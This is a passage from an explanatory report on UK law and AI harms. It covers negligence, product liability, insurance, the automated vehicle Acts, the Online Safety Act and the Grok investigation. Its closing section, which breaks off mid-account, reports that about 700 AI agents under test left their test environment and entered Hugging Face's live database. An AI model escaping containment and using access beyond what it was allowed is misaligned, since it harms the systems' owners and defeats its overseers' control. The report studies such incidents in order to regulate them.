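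Proving the claim also costs money. The customer needs the record of the conversation, the instructions that the retailer gave the model, and perhaps the developer's test results. Courts can order defendants to disclose documents, but the Law Commission expects trade secrets to obstruct this and experts on these systems to be expensive. A claimant who loses an injury case does not usually have to pay the defendant's legal costs, but somebody still has to pay her own experts. A solicitor working on a no-win, no-fee basis may decide that £110,000 is too little to justify suing a large American company. She has three years to bring an injury claim, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model that her expert wants to test.

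Judges have some ways of helping claimants who lack evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a court should view the claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, where the defendant's breach of duty had made proof difficult. The Taskforce thinks this approach could apply to a company that failed to keep required records of what went into its AI system. The customer could rely on it if the retailer had kept no chat logs.

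Courts can also relax the rules on causation. Normally a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos fibres at several employers, and scientists could not show whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that a court might take a similar approach to AI because it is opaque. Courts have so far limited *Fairchild* to personal injury, so it would cover the burns but not the damage to the kitchen. Where several wrongdoers acted together to cause damage, a claimant may also succeed against one whose negligence contributed materially to it.

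These causation rules would help most against two companies that had both been careless. They do not help a claimant who cannot show that the developer was careless, which is the boiler customer's main obstacle. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, was more pessimistic than the Taskforce, and the boiler case supports her view on claims against developers. The Taskforce itself accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops. That development depends on people bringing cases and refusing to settle them, but most claims of this size settle.

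### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 already makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable, so the claimant does not have to prove fault. She has to show that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and that the defect caused her damage. The reasons for this rule apply fairly well to AI. Manufacturers can insure against losses and spread the cost among their customers, and an injured person can seldom find out what went wrong in the factory.

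The Act applies to products, which it defines as "any goods or electricity". Its definition of goods mentions crops, ships and aircraft (Marks & Clerk, *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law*, 2026). The Taskforce thinks the Act generally covers AI that forms part of a physical product, but not AI supplied purely as software or as a service. Its draft put chatbots built on language models outside the Act, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. So the customer cannot use the Act to claim over the retailer's assistant or the developer's model. If the manufacturer had built the same model into the boiler's control panel and the same words had appeared there, she could have sued the manufacturer without proving carelessness.

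The boiler is certainly a product, but that does not help her either. Its valve wore out after years of use, and the right to sue under the Act ends ten years after the producer supplied the item.

If software did count, the Act would cover both of her losses. It applies to death, personal injury and damage to private property above £275, but not to business property or pure economic loss, so the café would still recover nothing.

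The producer could then try the development risks defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The developer would say that nobody could have predicted this answer to this message. An English judge rejected a similar argument in 2001, in a case about blood that carried hepatitis C. The blood service could not tell which bags were infected, but it knew that some were, and the judge held that the defence does not protect a producer that knows of the risk. Developers know that language models sometimes give confident false answers, so the defence ought to fail for an ordinary error. It would have more force if the model had failed in a way that no researcher had seen before.

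The Law Commission now wants to change the definition. In its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), it called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 and will take responses until 14 January 2027. A final report should follow in late 2027, according to its project page, *Product liability*. Ministers would then have to decide whether to legislate, so any change is probably years away.

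The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them, and to make their developers liable, according to The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). The Commission also asks whether models should count as products, as well as the systems that other firms build on them. This is the paper's most important question for the boiler customer. If only systems counted, the retailer would be strictly liable because it built the assistant, but the model's developer might not be. If models counted too, she could sue both the retailer and the developer.

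Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes how the Commission has also proposed sharing the risk when proof is exceptionally difficult. A claimant with an arguable case could make the defendant choose either to accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50%, or to contest it and take on the burden of disproving it. On £110,000, acceptance would give the customer about £55,000 before any adjustment. That might be fair in the hard version of the case, where nobody knows why a well-tested assistant failed. In the original version, she has enough evidence to seek the full sum.

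She would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury, because the Commission has invited views on presuming causation but has not proposed it. The Commission would also keep the development risks defence. On both points, the proposals give claimants less than they might have had. The EU's new product liability rules, by contrast, allow courts to presume causation in some cases. Those rules do not apply in Great Britain, but EU member states must adopt them by 9 December 2026.

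### How the companies divide the bill

If the court finds that both companies' negligence caused the customer's injury, she can collect the whole £110,000 from either. The one that pays can claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, and the court divides the loss according to responsibility. If it put 70% on the retailer and 30% on the developer, the developer's share would be £33,000.

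The 1978 Act allows companies to limit contribution between themselves by an express term, so if the contract cap is wide enough to cover contribution, the retailer gets £6,000 and bears the other £104,000. If the customer can prove only that the retailer was careless, the retailer would recover nothing unless the bad answer broke a promise in its contract with the developer, and developers often promise little about accuracy in their standard terms.

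A&O Shearman's lawyers call companies in this position the "squeezed middle", because they owe duties to the people below them and cannot pass the cost up. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had this imbalance in mind when it objected to developers' freedom to shift liability. Whittaker, one of the experts the Taskforce consulted, refers readers to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Risky Business* for how negotiations over liability work in practice. A retailer that spends £6,000 a year is unlikely to be able to negotiate.

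The retailer could challenge the cap under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The Act bars a business from limiting its liability for injury caused by its negligence, but the Court of Appeal held in 1987 that this ban protects the victim and does not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them ultimately pays. So the retailer would have to argue that the cap is unreasonable. A court would consider the two sides' bargaining strength, the developer's resources and whether the developer could have insured against the liability.

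Two cases show how uncertain the outcome is. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), a farmer lost about £61,000 when a cabbage crop failed, and the House of Lords refused to let the seed merchant limit its liability to the price of the seed, about £200. The merchant could have insured without raising its prices much. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld limits in a software contract between experienced companies of similar bargaining strength. A small retailer on a developer's standard terms looks more like the farmer. But if the developer chose another country's law to govern the contract, the retailer might not be able to use the 1977 Act at all.

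An insurer would pay for most of these losses, either at first or in the end. The customer's home insurer would probably pay for the repairs and then claim the £30,000 from the retailer in her name. The retailer's public liability policy would normally cover injury and property damage, though a policy may exclude professional advice or AI, and the law does not require most shops to have one. The Law Commission worries that uncertainty about liability makes insurance for AI harder to obtain, which would leave some victims with nobody able to pay them. The café would have to claim on its own business interruption policy, and many such policies pay only if the insured premises are damaged or the insured has bought extra cover for loss of access. Self-driving vehicles are an exception, since the law makes the insurer pay the victim first.

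If the retailer becomes insolvent, the customer can claim directly against its insurer under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, up to the limits of the policy. If the retailer has no policy, she joins the other unsecured creditors and may recover only a small fraction of her claim. The developer is then the only defendant worth suing. The £6,000 cap does not bind her, because she never agreed to it. If she can prove that the developer was careless, it must pay her the full £110,000 and try to recover the retailer's share from the insolvent retailer.

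The table assumes that the retailer was careless, that the cap holds and that the customer was not at fault.

| Sum | If the retailer is solvent or insured | If the retailer is insolvent and uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, £80,000 | Retailer or its insurer | Customer, unless she proves the developer careless |
| Damage to the home, £30,000 | Retailer or its insurer | Customer or her home insurer, unless the developer was careless |
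| Café's takings, £50,000 | Café, or its own insurer if the policy covers it | The same |
| Developer's part of the £110,000 | Nothing, or up to £6,000 if it was at fault | Nothing, or the full £110,000 if she proves it careless |

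## Automated vehicles: a UK statute that makes the insurer pay first

If nobody was careless, the boiler customer gets nothing in negligence. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car could face the same problem, since there is no human driver to blame and any mistake is somewhere in the software. For road vehicles, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the vehicle's insurer pay the victim without proof of fault. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* added duties for the company behind the driving system. These are the only UK statutes that reallocate liability for what an AI system does, and so far hardly anyone has been able to use them.

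### The insurer pays first and recovers later

Suppose a self-driving car turns across a cyclist, breaks her leg and wrecks her bicycle. To claim from the car's insurer under section 2 of the 2018 Act, she has to show that the car was driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, that it was insured, and that it caused the accident at least in part. She doesn't have to explain why the software turned. Someone hurt while sitting in the car can claim in the same way.

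The insurer must pay for death, injury and damage to property, but not for damage to the car or to property in the insured person's care. Compulsory motor insurance law caps payments for property damage at a figure above £1 million. The scheme excludes financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage, as negligence law usually does.

The insurer can reduce or avoid payment in only a few cases. If the cyclist was partly to blame, a court can reduce her damages as in any other road accident. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because they carelessly let it drive itself when it was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. Even then, the insurer must pay the cyclist, and can then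 recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

Once the insurer has settled the claim, section 5 makes anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer or a software supplier, liable to the insurer to the same extent. The law firm briefing *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (HSF Kramer, 2018) points out that this liability comes from existing common law and product liability law. The 2018 Act therefore creates no new claim against the developer, but it moves the job of proving the developer's fault from an injured person to an insurance company, which has lawyers, engineers and perhaps dozens of similar claims to compare.

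HSF Kramer also wrote that the owner pays if the vehicle is uninsured, but the Act makes the owner liable only where the law did not require ordinary insurance, as with some public bodies and Crown vehicles. The victim of a private car that was uninsured when it should have been insured cannot use section 2, and would have to rely on ordinary claims or the fund that motor insurers run for victims of uninsured drivers.

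### Who answers for the driving

The 2018 Act covers compensation, while the 2024 Act sets out accountability duties that start before the vehicle reaches the road. The Transport Secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or watching the road. Ministers must judge this against a statement of safety principles, approved by both Houses, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, so a car could be authorised for motorways but not for city streets.

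Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. The company must be of good repute and have enough money. Where nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, as in a driverless taxi, regulations can also require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The two roles are roughly those of developer and deployer. If an operator's failure was the sole cause of a traffic offence, ministers can't penalise the self-driving entity for it.

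*Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), part of the official notes, explains that authorisation changes who is legally responsible for the vehicle's behaviour. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives while the system is engaged. If it jumps a red light, the company faces the consequences. The protection ends if the vehicle asks the user to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed, although the vehicle must still cope safely with their failure. The user also remains responsible for being fit to drive, for paying tolls and for where they leave the car after getting out. Anyone who relies on the protection in court must prove they were the user-in-charge.

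Ministers can respond to a breach by suspending or withdrawing the authorisation, ordering changes or imposing a fine, and regulations may tie the maximum fine to turnover. Ministers can also issue a redress notice, which can order the company to compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". This covers more than the insurer's liability, and a road user can recover the money as a debt. But only a minister can start the process, and nobody has a right to a notice.

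The strictest provisions concern information. It is an offence for a company to give ministers false or misleading information that bears on safety, or to withhold such information when it must provide it, unless the company took all reasonable precautions. Individuals convicted of these offences can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The company may have to nominate a person responsible for the information, who also commits the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Model developers face no comparable offences when they give test results to AISI, because they do so voluntarily.

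Inspectors will investigate what went wrong. They can demand data, search premises and take evidence, usually with a warrant, and they can look into incidents that only had the potential to cause harm. Their job is to reduce risk, and they may not express an opinion on blame, much like the investigators of air and rail accidents. Under the 2024 Act they are civil servants whom the Transport Secretary appoints on terms the Transport Secretary sets, although people often call them independent. A cyclist's lawyer could find an inspector's report very useful, since it may contain findings from which a reader could infer fault. Regulations determine whether a court may see it.

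### What is in force

The insurer's duty to pay has been in force since 21 April 2021, according to *Automated vehicles*, the annotated text of that part of the 2018 Act. It applies only to vehicles on an official list. The government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still had no vehicles on it in May 2026, so the duty had not applied to any vehicle in its first five years.

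The central parts of the 2024 Act are not in force, including authorisation, the duties of the self-driving company, the driver's protection, the information offences and the inspectors. The Department for Transport expects to bring them in by late 2027, according to its guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Ministers began with less central provisions. Permits for automated passenger services, which replace taxi, private hire and bus licensing, became available on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, businesses may not market a vehicle to British drivers as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it has official approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The draft safety principles were out for consultation until 9 September.

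In the meantime, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver. A successful applicant's vehicle goes on the 2018 list, so the first vehicle piloted would also be the first covered by the insurer-first rule. The applicant has to show that its policy covers the insurer's liability under section 2, and must report some safety incidents within 24 hours.

On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London's first robotaxis, which run on software from the British company Wayve. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars operate on private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that nobody had used the driverless permit route. By November, driverless operation in London still had no permit approval, and the American company Waymo had postponed its planned launch from September to 2027, according to *Waymo takes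 autonomous taxis off US motorways* in Auto Express.

The safety driver matters to anyone these cars injure, because a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by a firm of solicitors, concludes that the safety driver would appear to rule out the insurer-first route, so a victim may have to sue in negligence. People injured by the AI-driven cars on London's streets are still largely in the position of the boiler customer.

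### The boiler claim under the vehicle rules

If Parliament had applied the same scheme to home-service assistants, the retailer would have to insure its assistant, and the insurer would pay whenever the assistant caused an injury while no employee was controlling or monitoring it.

The customer would receive the full £110,000, less any reduction for her own carelessness. The worn valve would not defeat her claim, because the assistant need only be part of the cause. She would gain most if the retailer had tested the assistant thoroughly, because the insurer would bear a loss that now falls on her.

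Even a careful retailer would bear the cost, through its premium. Customers would therefore regain the right they lose when a retailer automates carefully. If the retailer became insolvent, they could still claim from the insurer, provided that the retailer had bought the policy the law required.

An ordinary liability insurer takes over the retailer's rights against the developer, which are subject to the £6,000 cap. Under section 5, the insurer would instead have the customer's claim, which the cap does not limit, so it could sue a careless developer for the whole £110,000. If the retailer had been careless too, the developer could then seek a contribution from it, and on the earlier 70/30 split would end up paying £33,000. Developers might respond with terms that make the retailer indemnify them, so a bill that copied section 5 would also need to control those terms.

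The insurer would still have to prove the developer was at fault. Unlike a car, a chatbot is probably not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so the insurer would often bear the loss itself unless Parliament accepted the Law Commission's proposals on software. The café would get nothing from the insurer in any version of the case. A minister with a power like the redress notice could order payment for its lost takings, but only if Parliament wrote the power to cover neighbours as well as users.

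| Who | Present law | Vehicle-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, if the retailer was careless | £110,000 after proving it | £110,000 without proving it |
| Customer, if nobody was careless | Nothing in negligence | £110,000 from the insurer |
| Café | Nothing | Nothing, unless a minister orders redress |
| Developer, if 30% responsible and the retailer's side pays first | £6,000, if the cap holds | £33,000, unless the retailer must indemnify it |

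### Why a general-purpose model is harder to cover

The 2018 Act can make an insurer liable without fault because an official has already decided which vehicles the Act covers. No British authority approves foundation models or keeps a list of them. A bill could instead cover any AI system that acts without human monitoring but, as the robotaxis show, a company could easily avoid that rule. A retailer might pay one employee to "monitor" four hundred conversations at once and argue that its assistant was supervised. The test would have to be whether the person had a real chance to step in.

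Driving is also a defined task. Officials can compare a car with a competent driver on particular roads and in particular weather, and crashes are easy to see. A foundation model has no single job, so there is no single human to compare it with. It might give bad gas advice, libel somebody or help a student cheat, and only the first of these resembles the accidents that the 2018 Act covers. This objection is much weaker for a product built on the model, because a regulator could reasonably compare a boiler assistant with a trained gas adviser, or a diagnostic tool with a radiologist. The scheme therefore suits particular uses by deployers much better than the underlying model, and it would fit awkwardly in a bill aimed at frontier developers.

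Drivers have had to hold insurance since the 1930s, so the 2018 Act needed only to extend what those policies covered, in a market with decades of claims data. British employers must insure against injuries to their staff, but most shops don't have to insure against injuries to their customers. For foundation models, Parliament would have to create a duty to insure, set a minimum level of cover and decide who buys it. A duty on deployers would be the closest copy of the motor scheme, but it would fall on the businesses with the least influence over how the model behaves.

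### Can anyone buy insurance for AI?

A compulsory scheme works only if insurers will sell the cover. Many existing policies do not mention AI, so a claim depends on whether general terms such as "bodily injury" include it. Some American insurers have started to exclude AI risk explicitly. From January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wordings, gave insurers optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for some of its professional and management policies.

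Other firms sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses, including legal claims by customers, when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. An assistant whose accuracy dropped from 95% to 85% might qualify. An assistant that had always been wrong 5% of the time might not, even if one of its errors was about a gas leak. The motor scheme pays the victim whether or not the system has got worse. To match it, a bill would have to specify what policies must cover, as the law does for cars, rather than simply require businesses to buy those on sale.

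In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault, up to €2 million for death or injury, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Insurance Europe, which represents the industry, opposed a general insurance requirement. It argued that AI uses were too varied for one rule and that insurers lacked the claims data to price the risks. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its own liability proposal in 2022, planning to revisit it later, and withdrew the whole proposal in 2025.

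The lack of data is a fair objection to covering every use of AI at once. It is weaker for a few physical uses, such as advice about gas, because insurers already know what burns and house fires cost, and a trial would show how often AI assistants cause them. Requiring insurance that no insurer will sell amounts to a ban, so Parliament would probably have to start with uses like these and phase in the rest.

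A harder problem is that claims could be correlated. Two drivers seldom crash for the same reason on the same day, so motor insurers can spread the risk across their customers. But thousands of retailers may use the same model for their assistants, and a bad update could make all of them unsafe overnight. An insurer covering many of these retailers would face their claims all at once. The government could support the market, as it has for terrorism insurance since 1993 through Pool Re, a reinsurer that insurers fund and the Treasury backs. Insurers would also want to know which model each customer uses, but few ask this for standard business policies.

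The American law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that developers should have to carry liability insurance for the largest dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because a company that would go bankrupt before paying the full damages has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Weil accepted that some losses would be too large to insure, and proposed punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers take account of them. English courts rarely award punitive damages, so that part would need legislation. Nuclear power is a closer British precedent. A nuclear site's operator is liable without proof of fault up to a cap, and must hold insurance or other approved funds to cover that liability. Like a self-driving car, however, a nuclear site needs a licence before it can operate.

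## AI chatbots: the Online Safety Act and the Lords vote of March 2026

The 2018 vehicle scheme compensates the victim before settling who is to blame. The Online Safety Act 2023, by contrast, gives a regulator, Ofcom, strong powers over companies but gives injured users no right to compensation. Parliament designed the Act for social networks and search engines, so it covers chatbots unevenly. In March 2026 the House of Lords passed two proposals to fill the gaps.

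Eight in ten children and two-thirds of adults in the UK use AI chatbots, and both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

### What the Act requires, and which chatbots it misses

The Act applies to services on which users see each other's content (user-to-user services), to search engines and to sites that provide pornography. User-to-user and search companies must assess the risk that people in the UK will come across illegal content, and assess it again before making a significant change. They must take proportionate steps to keep users away from "priority" illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images, intimate images shared without consent and, since a recent change, material encouraging suicide or self-harm. They must also remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Services that children are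 likely to use need a separate risk assessment, and those that allow pornography must check users' ages effectively.

According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. ChatGPT can search the web, and Ofcom's chief executive told the Financial Times that OpenAI has accepted that the Act applies to it (Biometric Update, *Effectiveness of age gates for social media algorithms, chatbots next targets*). A companion chatbot that answers only from its model may be outside the Act, even if teenagers use it heavily.

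The boiler retailer's assistant is probably outside the Online Safety Act too. Extending the Act to cover it would do little to protect the customer, because bad advice about gas is dangerous but is not illegal content.

Ofcom first gathers evidence, which it can compel companies to supply. If it finds a failure, it issues a provisional decision and lets the company respond before making a final one. It can order the company to comply or to remedy the harm, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it in the UK (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

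### Ofcom and Grok

On 5 January 2026 Ofcom contacted X about reports that people were using its Grok chatbot account to digitally undress people in photographs and make sexualised images of children. It opened a formal investigation a week later. Because Grok was posting on X, a social network, the Act treated its images like any other user's. Ofcom has been examining whether X assessed the risks properly and did enough to keep illegal images from its users.

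Nine months later Ofcom still had not decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom said in its October update that it had collected its evidence and would now reach a view, and X would then have the right to respond before any final decision. The investigation had already led X to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. When Ofcom found that unverified accounts could still see some pornography, X restricted that too.

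Grok is also available as a separate service run by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Because of the gap in the Act, Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made there. The company nevertheless blocked people from generating images of real people in revealing clothing after Ofcom contacted it. It later stopped UK users from making pornography with the service and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion characters, such as Ani. Ofcom therefore got much of what it wanted on illegal images, though it had no legal power to demand the changes or to fine the company for refusing.

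Ofcom opened another investigation in January, into whether Novi, which runs the companion chatbot service Joi.com, checks that its users are adults. It had already fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of real people, over its age checks. These cases rely on the pornography rules, which cover a chatbot even if only the user sees what it produces.

Ofcom often prefers persuasion to formal investigation. In *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*, it compares investigations to criminal cases, which take time, and says that other methods often prevent harm sooner. This is reasonable for a regulator that supervises more than 100,000 companies, but it depends on companies being willing to cooperate.

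### Kidron's offences and the government's power

Baroness Kidron, an independent crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, wanted criminal offences. She told peers about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who took his own life after, in her account, a Character.AI chatbot had coerced and encouraged him. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States. She argued that a parent in Britain had nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not regard a chatbot as a person they can pursue. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the exchanges.

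Her first amendment to the bill would make it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatens public safety. It would also be an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing those risks, or without acting on a risk the provider had found. Peers passed the amendment by 203 votes to 148 on 18 March, as de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. They also added her related clauses, which UK Parliament's official list of amendments, *Crime and Policing Bill*, sets out in full.

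These went much further. They covered all illegal content and, for users under 18, content harmful to children, designs that coerce a child into continuing to talk, and chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they are human. Providers would have had to test their products, keep written assessments, and refer users who asked about suicide to the Samaritans or a similar service. The maximum penalty would have been five years in prison. A director or manager who consented to an offence or connived in it would have been guilty along with the company.

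Kidron's clauses also contained a serious drafting error. One would have required a companion chatbot to use language suggesting that its relationship with the user should exclude the user's other relationships, presumably the opposite of what she intended.

The government's amendment gave the Secretary of State power to change the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit or assist priority offences. It created no offence and no immediate duty. Peers backed the amendment the same evening by 83 votes to 64, so the bill went back to the Commons with both schemes in it.

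### Intent, foreign companies and ministerial power

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that Kidron's offences would criminalise people who neither knew nor intended that a chatbot would produce the content. Defendants would have a defence if they proved that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad answers. Rules of this kind are not unusual in safety law. The Automated Vehicles Act, for example, lets companies defend themselves by showing that they took precautions. But AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so almost any supplier would probably have committed the basic offence and had to rely on the defence.

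Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison: the engineer, the employee who pressed "publish", the chief executive or the investors. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing a chatbot in its App Store. Kidron's clause on directors covered senior managers, but the words "create, supply, or otherwise make available" set no obvious limit on liability for people below them. A clause that defined the provider as whoever controlled the chatbot's content applied only to court orders, not to the offences.

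The government's approach also raises the question of intent, because much content is illegal only if the person responsible meant it in a particular way, and a chatbot has no intentions. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones therefore wanted any regulations to remove the need to prove human intent behind AI-generated content. Otherwise a company could argue that its chatbot's threats or encouragement were not illegal content. His proposal concerns what a regulator can order a company to prevent, so Parliament could accept it without making unintended harm punishable by prison.

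Hanson said that the new offences would apply only to businesses based in the UK, although most of the big chatbots are American. Kidron had tried to deal with this by letting Ofcom ask a court to block an offending chatbot. But that clause applied only to providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act and to offences connected with the regulated service. So the blocking power might not have covered standalone chatbots outside the Act, which were the main reason for the amendments.

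The government's power can reach services provided from abroad if they have sufficient links with the UK, but fines on them may be hard to collect. In March Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £520,000, and its lawyer replied with a cartoon of a giant hamster. City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* put the total fines under the Act at nearly £3 million, much of it unpaid. Kidron had told peers that Ofcom had issued only one fine, of £55,000. The higher figure weakens her claim that Ofcom hardly ever used its powers, but the unpaid fines support her wider complaint about enforcement.

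Peers from several parties disliked the amount of power the government wanted. Davies called the proposed power "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers", using the legal term for a power to rewrite an Act by regulations. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, compared it to introducing "a third of the Online Safety Act", according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. Kidron said officials could not promise her that generative AI or search would eventually be covered. She also said the power did not extend to legal content that harms children.

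Hanson replied that ministers needed flexibility because no stable technical line separates one kind of chatbot from another. He added that both Houses would have to approve any regulations. For the important choices, Clement-Jones wanted the stronger "super-affirmative" procedure, which would let Parliament comment on a draft before ministers finalised it. Davies also feared that a future government could use the power to remove all regulation of AI. The text makes that difficult, because ministers may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm. However, they can exempt particular kinds of AI service from any new duties, or never make the regulations.

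Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*, raised a different objection. He thought chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act that was already too prescriptive.

### What became law

On 14 April the Commons rejected all of Kidron's chatbot amendments. MPs proposed instead that ministers report to Parliament on their progress towards regulations by the end of the year. Kidron called this "process, not action" and asked the Lords to insist on her version. The Lords refused by 121 votes to 115 on 16 April, according to UK Parliament's record of the division, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April without the offences.

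The government's power is now in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds a section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Ministers can apply the existing illegal content duties to "providers of AI services" or write similar ones. They can also extend Ofcom's power to investigate and fine. The 2026 Act allows for enforcement but does not mention redress. Kidron had said in her last speech that the promised regulations covered neither.

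Hanson had promised a consultation before any regulations. The Act sets no deadline for making them, and Rough's briefing *AI safety* found that ministers had not used the power by mid-October. Until they do, the provider of a standalone chatbot has the same duties on illegal content as before the vote, which may be none. The progress report is due by 31 December 2026 unless ministers publish draft regulations first. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* expected ministers to also use powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law at the same time and could help with harms to children that are not illegal.

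The 2026 Act did introduce some criminal liability for AI. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) adds that a similar offence covers tools for generating intimate images, and that companies as well as individuals can commit both. Section 250 also makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their authority. The two AI offences target tools adapted or made for abuse, so they probably do not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that a user has tricked into producing the same material.

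### Who has the duty, and what a user can claim

The Online Safety Act places duties on whoever provides the service. OpenAI is both the developer of the model behind ChatGPT and the provider of the service, so the duties apply to it. If a small company builds a companion chatbot on another firm's model, the small company has to assess the risks and pay any fine. Supplying the model does not by itself give the developer a duty under the Act.

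Section 216A could change this. It defines an AI service as an internet service capable of generating AI content, which arguably covers a developer's API. Ministers could therefore put duties on both the developer and the chatbot company, or make each responsible for different risks, but they have not said they will. Clement-Jones wanted regulations to define control across the whole AI supply chain and to make companies share technical documents with Ofcom. Without rules like these, Ofcom might have to ask a chatbot company for information that only the developer has.

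Kidron's offences would have reached further up the supply chain, because a developer that trains its model to hold human-like conversations could be said to have "created" a chatbot. The company that put the chatbot on the market would have supplied it, so prosecutors might have charged either or both. Her clauses would also have required the provider to assess the risks from its choice of underlying model, giving deployers a reason to ask developers for their test results.

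None of these schemes compensates injured users. Ofcom's fines do not go to victims, and although Ofcom can order a company to remedy harm, a user cannot force Ofcom to do so. Kidron's amendments included a right not to suffer serious harm from a chatbot's content, but a user could enforce it only by asking a court to order the provider to do something or stop doing it. That would have helped a parent whose child was still talking to the chatbot, but it provided no compensation for past injuries.

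The user has only the ordinary claims in contract and negligence, like the boiler customer. Clement-Jones told peers that the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, another American teenager, are suing in the United States on the basis that a chatbot can be a defective product. A British family would struggle to bring the same claim because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software supplied on its own. The 2026 Act may at least help with evidence. Once section 247 is fully in force, coroners investigating a child's death will normally have to notify Ofcom within five working days, so that it can order online services to keep their records of the child's activity.

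## AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Section 216A of the Online Safety Act lets ministers deal with illegal content that chatbots produce and with people who use AI to commit crimes. It does not fit the events of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without a human criminal behind them. Ministers added a clause about agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. Commentators disagree about how far the clause applies to the companies that train the models.

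### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models gained access to the database behind Hugging Face's live service, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. About 700 agents took part, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

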